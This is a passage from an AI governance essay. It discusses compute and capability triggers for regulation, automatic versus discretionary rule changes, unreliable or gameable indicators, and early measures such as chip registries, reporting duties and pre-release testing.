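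Duties on developers are not enough once other people can get dangerous results from a downloaded model. The second move should begin when such a model shows a dangerous capability when run with 100 times its usual inference compute, or when the open-weight lag in a dangerous field passes its trigger. Cloud companies would then have to identify their customers and report unusually heavy use, which they can do with existing tools. Secure hardware that confirms which model a customer ran is two to three years away. If progress is tenfold a year, that wait requires a margin of 100 to 1,000 times, so the government has to fund the hardware while the compute threshold is still in force.

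Monitoring cloud companies may not work for long. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Users could then run equally capable models without a cloud company, and the government would have to rely mainly on defences against the harm itself, such as faster software patching and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

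The plan should also allow the government to postpone the second move if two yearly readings in a row show efficiency improving less than twofold. This would spare cloud customers the extra scrutiny.

### Automatic triggers or official discretion

A legislature could write such triggers into law. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, law professor Skladany proposes that lawmakers pass rules now that take effect only if AI develops in a certain way, or that tighten gradually as models become more powerful. Companies would know the rules in advance, and politicians would not have to predict how AI will develop. AI companies have already promised voluntarily to add certain safeguards if their models gain certain capabilities, but Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company and carry no penalties.

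Automatic triggers would also help when officials keep expecting a trend to end. Winter and Bullock give the example of solar power in *Radical Optionality*. For over a decade, forecasters predicted that it would level off or shrink, while the industry grew about 25% a year. A rule tied to measured growth would have kept pace with the industry even though the forecasts were wrong.

One argument for discretion is that the measurements can change. Artificial Analysis, whose index gave DeepSeek's model a score of 65, changes the index's tests between versions, so Raschka used a different index to compare models over time. If a law took effect at a score of 65, the capability needed to trigger it would change whenever the company updated its tests. Developers would also know exactly what to stay below if the trigger were published. Some readings are also misleading, as when a wet winter raised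 the number of Thames Barrier closures to 50 in a year.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) examined how four AI governance frameworks, including the AI Act, provide for change, and found that none specifies what information should lead to a revision. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. That is a fair argument for flexible wording, but the European threshold shows how flexibility can lead to delay.

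The process should probably start automatically, with the final decision left to officials. When a reading passed its trigger, the regulator would have to publish the prepared change within 60 days. The change would take effect 90 days later unless the regulator gave written reasons for rejecting it. New reporting duties suit this procedure because a mistake is easy to correct. A ban on training or chip sales should need an explicit decision, since one bad measurement could do a lot of damage.

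### Missing and false warnings

A more basic problem, Barnett argues, is that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. A government might therefore learn where the limit was only after passing it.

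Officials can tell when a distributed training run is approaching a legal limit because they know the limit. They cannot calculate a safety margin in the same way for most dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows how much compute those capabilities require. A trigger of 32 uses precise figures for the lead time and efficiency rate, but it also depends on a guess about how much compute is dangerous. Capability tests can improve that guess, but officials would still have to make one.

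Secrecy generally makes the readings understate the risk. The true minimum compute may be lower than the lowest published figure, and the largest distributed run may be larger than any published. The open-weight lag, however, may be longer than it appears because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Only officials with access to those models could use the extra time.

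Some readings are much easier to fake than others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and suppliers, shippers and customers have records of a factory's output. But figures for the inference share and for the compute used in a private training run come mostly from the companies concerned. A regulator should seek a second source for those figures with different interests, such as an electricity supplier or a protected whistleblower. It could also treat a missing report as though the trigger had been reached, so that a company gains nothing by withholding one.

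### Acting before the signal

Signposts are best suited to controls that officials can replace, and they do not help with changes that governments cannot reverse. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, no change of policy could undo the release. Kolt and colleagues compare such cases to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best while the evidence is still thin and may achieve little once it is clear. Officials therefore have to decide before chips are dispersed or a model is released, even if the evidence is still thin.

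Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and checking their locations now. He would also require developers to report model capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, possibly with resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. He expects these measures to cost little compared with a halt.

In their essay, Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose a milder version of early action. They call it "radical optionality": governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate later. Their recommendations include:

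- reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers
- channels for sharing information with close allies
- legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute
- staff and facilities for testing models before release
- voluntary security standards to stop the theft of model parameters

They say this would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing the costs. That seems right for hiring experts, but less so for the mandatory pre-release testing they include as a possibility, which could delay a product. Definitions that regulators can change quickly also give companies less certainty and take some power away from legislators.

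Winter and Bullock also argue that, with so much at stake, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. This proves too much. It would justify expensive and intrusive measures as easily as cheap ones, and it gives no help in choosing among them. A break-even calculation is more useful:

lowest chance of need that justifies preparing = cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided by being ready

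Suppose, using invented figures, that developing chip meters costs $200 million and that having them ready in a crisis would avoid $10 billion in losses. The work is then worth paying for if the chance of needing the meters is above 2%, so people who disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 50% can still agree to start.

The same calculation is less favourable to measures that impose heavy burdens from the first day. Restricting chip sales to small buyers, for example, would burden harmless users whether or not a crisis came. Governments should therefore begin with a chip registry, capability testing and research on meters. They should leave out remote shutdown of chips at first, because the power it creates over other countries would be hard to give up.
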